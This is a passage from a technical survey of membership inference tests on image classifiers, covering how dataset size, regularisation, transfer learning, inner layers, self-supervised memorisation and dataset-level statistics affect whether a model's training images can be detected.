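At the 10% rate, the CIFAR-10 advantage falls from 81 points to 22 and then to 4.8, close to the prediction. For Patch Camelyon, it falls from 16.6 points to 4.4 and then to 0.5. The last drop is larger than predicted, but an advantage of half a point is hard to measure precisely.

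Across all the datasets, the fitted slope was −0.51 at a false-positive rate of 10%, −0.56 at 1% and −0.63 at 0.1%. The formula fitted to the transformer also predicted the results for heads trained on a ResNet-50, explaining 91% of the variation at the 10% rate and 79% at the 0.1% rate. It also held when small adjustable layers inside the ResNet-50 were trained on the new images along with the head. Zarifzadeh and colleagues' RMIA gave the same pattern, but with more noise at low false-positive rates.

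Having more classes also makes members easier to detect, although the simplified model predicts no effect. With 32 images per class and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA detected 3.5% of members when the network learned two of the CIFAR-100 classes and 21.1% when it learned 64 of them. The members of a large dataset can therefore still be detectable. ImageNet-1k has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, but it has 100 times as many classes and only about 1,300 images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10.

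The absolute detection rates are probably too high. Each network in these experiments trains on a random half of one fixed pool, so any two training sets share many images and the networks differ less than they would if each trained on a fresh sample. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes the test look stronger than it is. According to sampling theory, drawing N images from a pool of N₊ shrinks the variance to roughly 1 − N/N₊ of its true value. That fraction is one half here, so the standardised shift looks up to √2 (about 1.4) times too large. For an image with a true shift of 1, a factor of √2 would raise the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% from 1.8% to 4.7%.

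The actual inflation is probably smaller, because some of the variation comes from random starting weights and batch order, which the shared pool does not affect. The bias should barely change the slope of the power law, since the networks trained on half of the pool at every dataset size. But Carlini and colleagues used the same design, so their LiRA detection rates may be inflated as well.

### The most exposed images

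In the simplified model, the advantage falls at the same rate for every image, and unusual images start higher because they lie further from their class mean. To check this, Tobaben and colleagues measured LiRA's advantage separately for each Patch Camelyon image, using 257 networks that each served once as the target. The slope was between −0.48 and −0.57 for images at the 95th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles of exposure, as predicted, but only −0.27 for the single most exposed image.

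At a slope of −0.27, using 100 times as many images per class cuts the advantage by a factor of about 3.5, and a tenfold cut would take about 5,000 times as many. Even with 65,536 images per class, at a false-positive rate of 10%, LiRA detected the most exposed image in about 49% of the networks trained on it (median of six repeats). The average detection rate over all images was 10.5%.

The slope for the most exposed image steepened to −0.35 when Tobaben and colleagues used only the larger datasets, those with at least 32,768 images per class. Part of the slow decline may come from selecting the most exposed image, which can be a different image at each dataset size. A larger dataset contains more unusual pictures, so the maximum advantage can stay high even if the advantage for each image falls as the law predicts. Real images also include stranger outliers than a bell-shaped cloud does.

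Averages can hide such an image almost completely. Jälkö and colleagues cite an experiment by Aerni and colleagues in which a test detected one image 99.9% of the time at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the average detection rate over all images was 4%. Jälkö and colleagues also point out that most evaluations apply one threshold to the pooled scores of many images. The stated false-positive rate then holds only on average, and the rate for some images is much higher. This can change which of two training methods looks more private.

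### How much data would be enough

Differential privacy offers a yardstick. It is a guarantee about a training method, with two parameters, ε and δ, that are smaller when the guarantee is stronger. If a method satisfies it, then for any image and any test, whatever else the tester knows,

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

If a model is trained with differential privacy at ε = 1 and a tiny δ, no test can detect more than 27% of its training images at a false-positive rate of 10%, or more than 0.27% at 0.1%. Tobaben and colleagues used their fitted formulas to estimate how many images per class a two-class head trained without differential privacy would need before LiRA did no better than these limits.

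| Image | False-positive rate | Images per class needed to match ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10% | 160 |
| Average | 1% | 2,700 |
| Average | 0.1% | 19,000 |
| Most exposed | 10% | 7 million |

The 19,000 and the 7 million are not directly comparable because they refer to different false-positive rates. At a rate of 10%, the average image needs 160 images per class and the most exposed one needs 7 million, about 44,000 times as many. Tobaben and colleagues give no estimate for the most exposed image at stricter rates. Only about half of the 257 networks were trained without a given image, which is too few to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% for that image.

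The 7 million figure also extrapolates far beyond the largest dataset in the experiments, which had 65,536 images per class. If the steeper slope of the larger datasets continued, the true figure could be much lower. The average figures are more reliable, as 19,000 lies within the measured range for Patch Camelyon. A stronger guarantee of ε = 0.25 would need an estimated 320,000 images per class for the average image at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 5.5 billion for the most exposed image at 10%.

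Matching the limit does not give a network the guarantee of differential privacy, because the estimates concern only LiRA, and a better test might detect more. A network actually trained with differential privacy would also usually reveal far less than its formal limit allows. Tobaben and colleagues conclude that dataset size alone is not a practical protection, because it requires too many images per class. They add that with that many images per class and a good starting network, differentially private training often reduces accuracy only slightly anyway.

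### Networks trained from scratch

The power law describes networks whose inner layers trained little or not at all on the images in question, unlike a classifier trained on ImageNet from random starting weights. Tobaben and colleagues compared their formula with two results that Carlini and colleagues had published for networks trained from random starting weights. In both cases, LiRA had detected more members than the formula predicts. For CIFAR-10 networks with 2,500 images per class, the fitted coefficients give a detection rate of about 1.1% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while LiRA detected 8.4%. For CIFAR-100 with 250 images per class, they give about 8.5%, while LiRA detected 27.6%.

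One possible reason is that all the weights of a network trained from scratch are fitted to the images under test, so more weights can hold traces of them. Another is that Carlini and colleagues strengthened their test by querying the target model on altered copies of each image, which Tobaben and colleagues did not do.

The law itself may also fail for such networks. It requires the standardised shift to approach zero as the dataset grows, and Tobaben and colleagues warn that this might not happen in larger networks trained from scratch. A network with enough spare capacity could plausibly keep fitting an odd photograph closely no matter how many ordinary ones are added. Two results, each from a single dataset size, can't settle this because they don't show how exposure changes as images are added.

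### Regularisation and transfer learning

Better training methods can also weaken the trace. Jebreel, Sánchez, Mona Khalil and Josep Domingo-Ferrer tested how much LiRA detects when the developer trains the network well and the tester has no special access to it. They used Carlini and colleagues' recipe with stronger regularisation. They trained the image networks on flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured images, and on composites that combined parts of two images, with some dropout and stronger weight decay. In another setting, they took a network already trained on ImageNet and adapted it to the new images in five passes.

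The table gives results for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a set of about 52,000 photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes. The loss ratio is the average loss on unseen images divided by the average loss on training images. The detection rates are for LiRA with 256 shadow models. The threshold was set using the target's own members and non-members, which favours the tester.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy on unseen images | Loss ratio | Members detected at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
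|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | original recipe | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | strong regularisation | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | regularisation and transfer learning | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | original recipe | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | strong regularisation | 68.2% | 1.5 | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | regularisation and transfer learning | 83.6% | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| GTSRB | original recipe | 98.7% | 1.4 | 0.3% |
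| GTSRB | regularisation and transfer learning | 98.9% | 1.0 | 0.1% |

Strong regularisation cut detection roughly fourfold on CIFAR-10 and fivefold on CIFAR-100. Accuracy rose slightly on CIFAR-10 and fell by about a percentage point on CIFAR-100. Transfer learning cut detection further and gave the most accurate networks on all three datasets. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, detection on CIFAR-10 fell more steeply, from 4.0% with the original recipe to 0.25% with strong regularisation and 0.07% with transfer learning.

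These figures somewhat overstate the protection on CIFAR-10, because standard LiRA is not the best version of the test for well-regularised networks. It estimates a separate spread of logits for each image, and these estimates become unreliable when members and non-members differ little. At the 0.1% rate, a version with one shared spread for all images detected 3.5% of members of the regularised CIFAR-10 networks and 0.8% after transfer learning.

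Across 41 training set-ups, detection rose with the loss ratio, and networks with a ratio below 2 were much harder to test. Jebreel and Sánchez therefore suggest the ratio as a warning sign that a developer can compute easily, without running a membership test. The ratio is only a rough guide. After transfer learning, the CIFAR-100 network had a higher ratio than the one with regularisation alone (1.8 against 1.5), but LiRA detected fewer of its members. A very low ratio may also mean that the network has underfitted.

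Transfer learning protects the images used in the second stage of training. In both studies, the large collection used in the first stage had already shaped most of the weights, and neither study tested whether those earlier images could be detected. The low detection rates for CIFAR therefore do not show that the ImageNet images are hard to detect.

### Thresholds, precision and repeat runs

A real tester has to set the threshold without knowing the target's members, so Jebreel and Sánchez used the median of the thresholds that worked for the shadow models. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001% and computed precision for pools in which 10% or 1% of the candidates were members.

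For the overfitted CIFAR-10 networks, this made little difference. The test had a false-positive rate of 0.002%, and its precision averaged 99.5% with 10% members and 94.7% with 1%. Precision dropped to the 91% and 67% mentioned earlier for strongly regularised networks, and to 71% and 49% after transfer learning. On traffic signs with transfer learning, it was 33% and 26%, so most of the flagged images had not been in the training set. With a threshold chosen on the target itself, precision was 100% in every case, but only because the threshold could be set just above the highest-scoring non-member.

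Precision also varied widely between target networks, with a standard deviation of 45 points for CIFAR-10 with transfer learning and 1% members. The test detected only 0.084% of about 25,000 members, or roughly 21 images, so a few false positives could greatly lower the precision for some networks but not others. The version with a shared spread was steadier and kept the false-positive rate near 0.002% after transfer learning. Its average precision was 84% with 10% members and 59% with 1%.

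A looser threshold finds more members, but each detection is weaker evidence of membership. At a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, precision on CIFAR-10 when 1% of the images tested were members was 51% for the original recipe, 22% with strong regularisation and 5% with transfer learning.

Jebreel and Sánchez also tested whether LiRA flags the same images when the networks are retrained. They ran the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with the same settings but different random seeds, and counted an image as flagged in a run if LiRA detected it in at least one of the 128 networks trained on it. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, two runs agreed on about half of the images that either flagged. Of the 4,833 images flagged in at least one run, only 367 (7.6%) were flagged in all 12. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 2,748 of 18,132 (15.2%) were flagged in all 12.

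Agreement across 12 runs is a strict test, because images close to the threshold will cross it in some runs and not in others. Rankings were more stable. When Jebreel and Sánchez ranked all 50,000 images by how strongly the likelihood ratio separated members from non-members, the rank correlation between runs averaged 0.83. On average, 330 of the 500 most exposed images in one run were also among the 500 most exposed in another, and most of the rest fell only slightly below the cut-off.

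LiRA is therefore better at showing a developer which images are generally at risk than at producing a definitive list from one run. Even though runs disagree, a particular finished network can still hold traces. Its weights are fixed, so an image that stands out in it does so on every query. But a tester who calibrates with different shadow models may reach a different verdict on the same borderline image.

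### Datasets much larger than ImageNet

The largest experiments with strong membership tests were done on language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights on up to 50 million web documents each, and tested them with LiRA. With a single pass over the data and a standard ratio of data to weights, the AUC was always below 0.7 (guessing gives 0.5). It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest model.

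For a model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass over the data to 0.797 after ten. Dataset size had a less regular effect than the power law suggests. In single-pass training, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about 1 million documents and was below 0.7 for much smaller and much larger sets. A model that makes one pass over a small set has probably had too few updates to fit it well. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) used a simple loss threshold and found a steadier decline as the dataset grew at a fixed model size. Above a certain dataset size, the test failed for the average example.

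These results support the expectation that more data per weight weakens the trace, but they are limited evidence about image classifiers because the number of passes over the data differs. The ImageNet networks of Sablayrolles and colleagues trained on each photograph 90 times. If repetition has a similar effect on images, such a classifier could reveal more about its training images than a language model trained once on a much larger collection would reveal about its training text.

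The image studies leave a gap for large datasets such as ImageNet. Jebreel and Sánchez did not test membership in ImageNet, and they note that a similar study of large generative and multimodal systems would need far more computing power and data. In their review of membership tests, Jebreel and colleagues give the target classifier's accuracy on unseen images for four earlier tests on ImageNet. It ranged from 59% to 68%, while the best ImageNet classifiers reach about 95%. Rezaei and Liu tested two publicly released networks with about 80% accuracy, but their methods did not account for how difficult each image was.

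None of these studies measured how many members a strong test can detect at a very low false-positive rate in a classifier trained from scratch on all of ImageNet with a modern recipe, or on a much larger image collection. They also didn't track the most exposed images as such a dataset grew. One obstacle is computing time. For CIFAR-10, Jebreel and Sánchez needed about 29 hours to train 256 shadow models, compared with seven minutes for a single network.

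## Traces in the layers below the output

Developers often build object detectors, and classifiers that distinguish many similar categories, by replacing the last layers of a network already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet. Most of the tests so far start from the network's confidence in the candidate image's true label, which the new layers may not provide. A network adapted to sort X-rays, for example, no longer gives any probability to "whippet", so a tester cannot compute its loss on a photograph of a whippet to check whether the original network trained on it. The lower layers still come from the original training, however, and a tester who has the weights can examine them.

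### A network without its top layers

In a 2018 paper, Sablayrolles and colleagues tried to find the original training images after removing the top of the network. They split ImageNet-1k into two halves. The target network trained on about 590,000 images from the first half, and the remaining 50 images per class from that half served as non-members. The tester had the second half, with its labels.

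1. The tester takes the layers that are left and puts new, untrained layers on top.
2. The tester trains the new layers on the public half to predict the ImageNet labels.
3. The tester applies the loss threshold test to the completed network.

The new layers never train on the members or the non-members, so any difference in loss between the two groups must come from the layers below. The table gives the share of correct answers, where guessing scores 50%. The softmax layer is the final layer and produces one probability per label. The last block is the last of four stages in ResNet-101. In VGG-16, it is the fully connected layers, which hold most of the network's weights.

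| Augmentation | Layers replaced | ResNet-101 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | softmax layer | 73.4% | 74.8% |
| none | last block | 53.1% | 51.7% |
| flips, small shifts | softmax layer | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| flips, small shifts | last block | 53.1% | 52.2% |
| flips, stronger crops | softmax layer | 60.8% | 58.5% |
| flips, stronger crops | last block | 52.9% | 53.2% |

With their original softmax layers, the ResNet-101 trained without augmentation gave 90.4% and the one trained with flips and stronger crops gave 68.0%. Replacing the softmax layer therefore removed much of the trace, but not all. Replacing the last block removed nearly all of it, and augmentation then made almost no difference.

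An accuracy of 53% means that the true-positive rate is 6 points higher than the false-positive rate. If 53% of members and 47% of non-members have a loss below the threshold, a low loss multiplies the odds of membership by 1.13. This raises a photograph's chance of being a member from 50% to 53%, or from 1% to about 1.1%, which is too small a change to be useful evidence about one image. The difference is still real, because with 50,000 non-members chance would shift the accuracy by only about a tenth of a point. A few images could have much stronger traces than average, but Sablayrolles and colleagues did not report detection at low false-positive rates.

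The set-up favoured the tester because the networks had large generalisation gaps, the lower layers stayed exactly as the original training left them, and the tester had some 640,000 labelled images from the same source. Developers who adapt a network often adjust its lower layers too, which would probably make the trace even harder to detect.

Sablayrolles and colleagues trained 20 shadow models on the public half, each with different images held out, and compared their inner signals with those of the target. With only the softmax layer missing, this test was right 55% to 74% of the time, less often than the simpler method in all six settings. Two networks can do the same calculation with their units in a different order or on a different scale, so the signals have to be aligned before they are compared, and the alignment probably lost information.

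### Where memorisation sits

Feldman and Zhang turned to the inner layers to estimate memorisation scores with less computing. These scores measure how much a network's ability to label an image correctly depends on having trained on that image. They trained one ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100 and recorded the output of its second-to-last layer for every image. On these recorded outputs they trained 4,000 final layers, each using a random 70% of the images. This took 720 times less computing than training whole networks.

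Training only a new final layer on each subset produced almost no memorisation. Only 38 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25, against 18,099 when Feldman and Zhang trained the whole network on each subset. The better explanation is that the lower layers had already trained on every image, including those that a given final layer never used. They had learned to represent an odd photograph of a bee much like other photographs of bees, so a final layer trained without that photograph could still label it correctly. Lack of capacity in the final layer doesn't explain the result, since it has more than 200,000 weights. The accuracies on unseen images also fit this explanation, since the new final layers reached 75.8%, about the same as the 75.9% of the network trained on all the images, while whole networks trained on 70% of the images reached only 72.3%.

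Most of the memorisation therefore happens below the final layer. The experiment does not locate it more precisely, because it treats all the lower layers as one unit. The truncated networks of Sablayrolles and colleagues suggest that it lies mostly in the upper part of these layers, since the trace nearly disappeared when the last block was removed. But the two experiments measure different things. Feldman and Zhang counted correct labels, and a network with a new final layer can still label a training image correctly even when the loss on that image rises and the threshold test weakens.

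### Models trained without labels

Many of the networks that developers adapt were trained without labels. A common self-supervised method takes two random crops of the same picture and trains the network to compute similar representations (lists of numbers) for both. If one crop shows only water and the other a black swan, the network may learn to link that particular patch of water with a black swan.

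Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) tested for such links in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* They divided ImageNet into three parts, A, B and X, and trained one model on A and another on B. For an image in A, they cropped the largest piece of background that did not touch the main object. They then used model A to find the images in X with the most similar representations to the crop, and took the most common label among them as a guess at the missing object. Some backgrounds reveal the object, as when a basketball player suggests a basketball, so they made the same guess with model B. If only model A guesses correctly, the likely reason is that it trained on the image.

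For VICReg, a self-supervised method, model A's guesses were right nearly 95% of the time on the 1% of images where it was most confident. After 1,000 passes over the data, model A alone found the right label for more than 15% of its training images, and model B alone did so for fewer than 5%. Cases where only model B succeeds can arise only by chance, so Meehan and colleagues conclude that model A had memorised at least 10% of its training set in this sense. Model A also recovered some details finer than the label. ImageNet has a single class for badgers, yet from background alone model A retrieved European badgers for photographs of European badgers and American badgers for photographs of American ones.

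The "déjà vu score" used to compare methods is the difference in accuracy between the two models, each on its most confident 20% of guesses. It was 33 points for VICReg and 31 for Barlow Twins, but only 8 to 15 for three other methods. An ordinary classifier trained with labels scored 9, so the effect exists in supervised networks too. VICReg's score rose from under 10 to over 30 points between 250 and 1,000 passes through the training data. The score barely changed between 100,000 and 500,000 training images, whereas the power law for adapted classifiers predicts a clear fall. The standard check for overfitting, which trains a simple classifier on the representations and compares its accuracy on training and unseen images, showed none of this. The accuracy gap more than halved as the dataset grew.

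These scores come from the model's last layers, called the projector, which users normally discard. Without the projector the score drops a great deal, much as the trace did in the truncated classifiers, although Meehan and colleagues could still reconstruct some training images from what remained. When they trained the model for 20 more passes as a classifier on the same images, the score fell during the first few passes and then climbed almost back to its old level. This experiment did not cover adapting the model to different images.

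Most of these measurements needed ImageNet's hand-drawn boxes around objects, but *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* describes a version that uses the lower left corner of each picture as the background. This version shows the same trends but slightly underestimates memorisation.

The bigger obstacle is getting the second model. Outsiders usually can't train a comparable model on separate data, and developers often train the models they release on all of ImageNet, which leaves too few images for a second one. *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025) replaces the second model with a much simpler reference that only has to learn which backgrounds go with which objects. One version is a ResNet-50 trained to predict the label from the background crop. Another detects objects in the crop and combines them to estimate the probability of each label. An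 image counts as memorised if the tested model gets its label right and the reference gets it wrong.

For VICReg and Barlow Twins models trained on 300,000 images, the ResNet-50 reference gave average scores close to those from two models. But any two references, including the ones from the original method, agreed on only about 40% of individual images. A weak reference inflates the score because it misses links that a better one would learn from other pictures. The score fell as Kokhlikyan and colleagues let the object-based reference use more of the detected objects.

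They then measured publicly released VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO models trained on all of ImageNet. All of them memorised less than the versions trained on 300,000 images. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attributed this to the larger training set, but that explanation does not fit well with the flat curve between 100,000 and 500,000 images. Differences in how the released models were trained may account for part of the reduction.

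Déjà vu scores can also reflect things other than memorisation. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) compares them with a different memorisation score for self-supervised models. Both scores are higher on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, but masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of a picture, get very high déjà vu scores and low scores on the other measure. This may be because filling in pictures teaches a network the general skill of inferring objects from backgrounds.

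### Removing memorised labels through curvature

Another line of work looks for memorisation in the weights. The loss has high curvature in a direction if it rises sharply when the weights move that way. The loss on a memorised image is known to have high curvature, but according to *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025), the sharp directions differ from one memorised image to the next. These directions largely average out over thousands of images, while directions that many images share stay curved. Memorisation should therefore show up in the directions where the average curvature is low.

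Merullo and colleagues tested this on a vision transformer with 86 million weights, trained on ImageNet with 10% of the labels replaced by random ones. They used 10,000 training images to estimate the average curvature, split the weight matrices into components ranked by curvature, and deleted the low-curvature components that together accounted for a quarter of the total curvature. They did this only in the first and last of the network's 12 blocks, which had worked best in trials.

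The edit reduced the share of random labels the network reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. For the same images, the share given their true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on the validation images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, compared with 77.2% for a network trained without random labels. A simpler edit that ignores curvature removed as many of the random labels but restored fewer true ones (58.9%) and raised validation accuracy by less than one percentage point.

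This is good evidence that a network can store arbitrary labels in a part of its weights that it hardly uses for anything else. It is weaker evidence about the implicit traces of correctly labelled photographs, which share most of their features with other pictures. Merullo and colleagues did not run a membership test on the edited network. They also don't claim that the edit erases memories permanently, and think that some would probably return with further training.

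### Weights against outputs

A tester needs the weights if the original output layer is gone. When the classifier is intact, having the weights as well adds little for a tester in a realistic position, according to the evidence so far.

The theoretical argument for testing only outputs comes from Sablayrolles and colleagues, who proved in 2019 that the best possible test depends on the weights only through the loss. Practical results have mostly been consistent with this. In 2018 the same group knew of no test that did substantially better with all layers than with the final output, and their preliminary experiments found no substantial improvement either. Jebreel and colleagues restrict their 2026 review to tests that use only outputs, partly for this reason and partly because attackers seldom have the weights.

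Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, dispute the theorem's main assumption, that the probability of ending at given weights depends only on the training loss. That holds for a special kind of training with added noise and steps that shrink towards zero. Ordinary training takes a finite number of fairly large steps. Using a more realistic model of it, they derive a different best test, which needs the weights. Leaving out small terms that come from weight decay, the score of a candidate image is

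score = ℓ / (1 + μ) − (1/η) · [ ‖H⁻¹g‖² / n + 2 (H⁻¹G) · (H⁻¹g) ]

Here ℓ is the loss on the candidate image and g is its gradient with respect to the weights. G is the sum of the gradients for all the other training images, divided by the training set size n. H is the Hessian, η is the step size, and μ is the momentum coefficient, which sets how much of each step carries over into the next. A higher score suggests that the candidate was in the training set.

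The bracket is easiest to understand if training has reached an exact minimum, where the slopes of all the training images add up to zero. If the candidate is not a member, the slopes of the other images cancel by themselves, so G is zero and the bracket is positive. If the candidate is a member, the slopes cancel only when its own is included, so G equals −g/n and the bracket is negative.

On a set of shopping records, this test detected 7.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while LiRA detected 1.0%. The two were close on images. This test detected 0.9% of members for pictures of clothing and 0.5% for handwritten digits, while LiRA detected 0.6% for both. The networks were tiny, with a single hidden layer of six units for the clothing pictures. For a ResNet-18, which has 11.7 million weights, H would have about 137 trillion entries, so a tester would have to rely on approximations,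 which worked well in the small experiments.

The larger difficulty is that G requires every other training image, and the test gets much worse without them. Suri and colleagues argue that this knowledge doesn't explain their test's advantage over output-only tests, because an output-only test with the same knowledge had an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.791 for theirs. They propose the method for auditors who work with the developer's data. Outsiders trying to find out what a company trained on would not have that data.

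*LeakBoost* works without the other training images. It starts with random noise, adjusts it until the network's inner layers respond to it much as they do to the candidate image, and passes the result to an existing test. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 1%, this detected 11.8% of the training images of a small vision transformer and 20.2% of those of AlexNet, an older convolutional network. Four other tests that use the weights detected at most 1.3%, hardly better than guessing. For the transformer, the middle and late layers gave much stronger signals than the early ones, consistent with the results for the truncated networks.

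The gains mostly vanished on more modern convolutional networks. The method detected 2.2% of members for a DenseNet and 0.95% for a ResNet-18, and the latter is slightly less than guessing would detect. Its settings were also tuned on 2,000 known members of each target network, which a real tester would not have. The comparison left out LiRA, which used only the network's outputs in Carlini and colleagues' experiments and detected 8.4% of CIFAR-10 members at a false-positive rate ten times lower. The networks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they are no evidence that a tester with the weights would beat a strong test on the outputs.

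## Testing whether a whole set of images was used

A network's response to one photograph is usually too noisy to show whether the network trained on it, but a difference too small to see in one image can become clear across thousands. Many people, such as a photographer checking on her portfolio or a judge checking a benchmark, only need an answer for the whole set.

### How weak evidence adds up

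Suppose a membership test flags 54% of members and 50% of non-members. For one image, a positive result multiplies the odds of membership by only 1.08. Now suppose the tester applies it to 500 images. If none were members, the test would flag about 250 of them, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 11. If all were members, it would flag about 270. The excess of 20 is 1.8 standard deviations, and chance alone produces an excess that large about once in 27 tries. With 2,500 images, the expected excess is 100 and the standard deviation is 25. The z-score, which is the excess in standard deviations, is then 4, and chance produces that about 3 times in 100,000. In general,

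z = (TPR − FPR) · √n / √(FPR · (1 − FPR))

where n is the number of images. A test with half the advantage needs four times as many images to reach the same z-score. Tobaben and colleagues found that the advantage falls with the square root of the number of training images per class. For a fixed number of classes, a tester facing a larger training set therefore needs proportionally more images, or roughly a constant fraction of the set.

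The formula assumes that the test's errors on different images are independent. Near-duplicates violate this assumption, since a hundred frames of one video carry little more information than a single frame, and so does anything that shifts the network's responses to many images at once. If the results for any two images have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the count grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.001, the z-score for 2,500 images falls from 4 to 2.1, and adding more images cannot raise it above about 2.5. *How Much of My Dataset Did You Use?* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured the covariance between membership estimates for pairs of images in a collection without duplicates and found that most values were close to zero. This supports the assumption, although such a measurement would not distinguish a correlation of 0.001 from zero.

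The formula also assumes the 50% for non-members is known. In practice, the tester has to measure it on comparison images, and much of the dispute about dataset-level tests is about how to choose those images.

### Comparing distributions of confidence

In 2018, Sablayrolles and colleagues built a dataset-level test from one number per image, the highest confidence that the network gives to any label. The tester doesn't need the true labels. The test compares two collections by their Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference, at any confidence level, between the shares of their images that fall below it. To decide which of two sources a group of images came from, the tester picks the source at the smaller distance from the group. For a single image, this reduces to a confidence threshold.

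With networks trained on ImageNet-1k, 10 to 20 images were enough to tell training images from the general photographs of YFCC100M or from the rest of the full ImageNet collection, which has about 22,000 categories. Telling them from the validation images took about 500. The test worked better on networks with more capacity, which tend to overfit more.

The figure of 10 to 20 images provides almost no evidence of membership. A network trained on ImageNet-1k is more confident about pictures of its 1,000 classes, including pictures it has never processed, than about arbitrary snapshots, so validation images would also stand out from YFCC100M. Comparing training images with validation images is much closer to a membership test because both groups show the same classes and the organisers gathered them by the same method.

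### Finding validation images in the training data

The labels of the ImageNet validation images are public, so a dishonest competitor can train on some of them and report an inflated validation accuracy. Sablayrolles and colleagues tested for this by comparing the distribution of the network's confidence on the validation images with that on the test images. Because the test labels are secret, the test images serve as examples known not to be in the training set. If the network was not trained on any validation images, the two distributions should be the same.

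The tester rejects that hypothesis if the distance exceeds a threshold t. For large samples of n and m images and a false-alarm probability of α,

t = c(α) · √((n + m) / (n · m)), where c(α) = √(−½ · ln(α/2))

At the 5% level, c is 1.358. With 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, the square root in the formula for t is 0.00548, so t is about 0.0074. The two shares may therefore differ by at most about three quarters of a percentage point at any level of confidence.

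Sablayrolles and colleagues then trained two networks on the ImageNet training set plus some of the validation images. The table gives the p-values, each the probability of a distance at least as large as the one observed if no validation images had been used in training.

| Validation images per class used in training | Share of the validation set | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.888 | 0.494 |
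| 2 | 4% | 0.228 | 0.107 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.068 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 20% | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| 20 | 40% | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

Small leaks are hard to find because the honest images dilute the signal. Let F_in be the distribution of confidence on members, F_out the distribution on non-members, and λ the share of the validation set that leaked. The validation images then follow the mixture λ · F_in + (1 − λ) · F_out, while the test images follow F_out. The difference between the two is λ · (F_in − F_out), so the expected distance is

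d(validation, test) = λ · d(members, non-members)

apart from sampling noise. The p-values give a rough idea of the distance between members and non-members. If the tests used all 150,000 images, the p-value of 0.068 corresponds to a distance of about 0.0071 for a leak of 10%, which implies a member/non-member distance of about 0.07 for ResNet-18. The same calculation gives 0.09 for VGG-16. Noise tends to increase the largest gap, so the true values are probably a little lower. A distance of 0.07 means that the best confidence threshold would be right about 53.5% of the time on a single image. The trace in these networks is therefore about as weak as in the example of 54% and 50%.

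With a distance of 0.07, a leak of 2% would shift the distribution by only 0.0014, about a fifth of the threshold. Detecting it reliably would take around two million images in each set, far more than ImageNet has. A leak of 10% can also escape detection at the 5% level, as it did for ResNet-18. This matters more to a judge, because a 10% leak would raise a network's validation accuracy from 70% to 73% if it labelled every leaked image correctly and still labelled 70% of the others correctly.

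### Dataset inference

*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) proposed a test for owners who suspect that someone trained a network on their private images or copied a network trained on them. The test uses the prediction margin, which is how much an image must change before the network gives it a different label. Training tends to increase the margin for the training images, and a copied network may inherit part of this increase.

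1. The tester adds random noise to an image in small steps, always in the same direction, until the network changes its label, and records the distance. Repeating this ten times with each of three kinds of noise gives 30 distances per image.
2. The owner measures these distances on the owner's own classifier, for private training images and for public images, and trains a small network to turn them into a score that separates the two groups.
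3. The owner measures the distances on the suspect network, for equal numbers of private and public images, and computes their scores.
4. A statistical test compares the two average scores. The result is either "stolen" or "inconclusive".

The method needs only the labels that the suspect network returns, but testing 100 images can take up to 30,000 queries. With 10 private images from CIFAR-10, the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁰ for a network of a different design trained on the owner's images, about 10⁻⁴ for a network trained only to reproduce the labels that the owner's network gave to other pictures, and 0.675 for a supposedly independent network. Copying a network through its outputs was harder to detect on CIFAR-100, where the p-value was about 0.1.

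Maini and colleagues also tested partial use by training a competitor's network on the competitor's own photographs of house numbers plus some of the owner's. With 10 revealed images, the p-value was 0.31 when the competitor used none of the owner's images and 0.008 when it used 30% of them.

Maini and colleagues support the method with a simplified model. Each image has some features that determine its label and D features of pure noise, and a linear classifier trains on m images. Each training image leaves its own noise in the weights, which raises its margin by a fixed amount on average. The noise from the other images makes a single margin vary by an amount that grows with √m, so a test on one image fails as the training set grows. Averaging the margins of all m training images reduces this variation by a factor of √m, which cancels the growth. They calculate that, with 50,000 training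 images and 900 noise features, a single-image test would be right 52.6% of the time and a whole-set test would almost never be wrong.

This guarantee depends on using the whole training set. If the owner reveals only k images, the same calculation gives an accuracy of Φ(√(k · D) / (2√(2m))), where Φ is the bell-curve function introduced earlier. For k = 10 this is about 56%, so the model does not account for the tiny p-values that the real experiments produced with 10 images.

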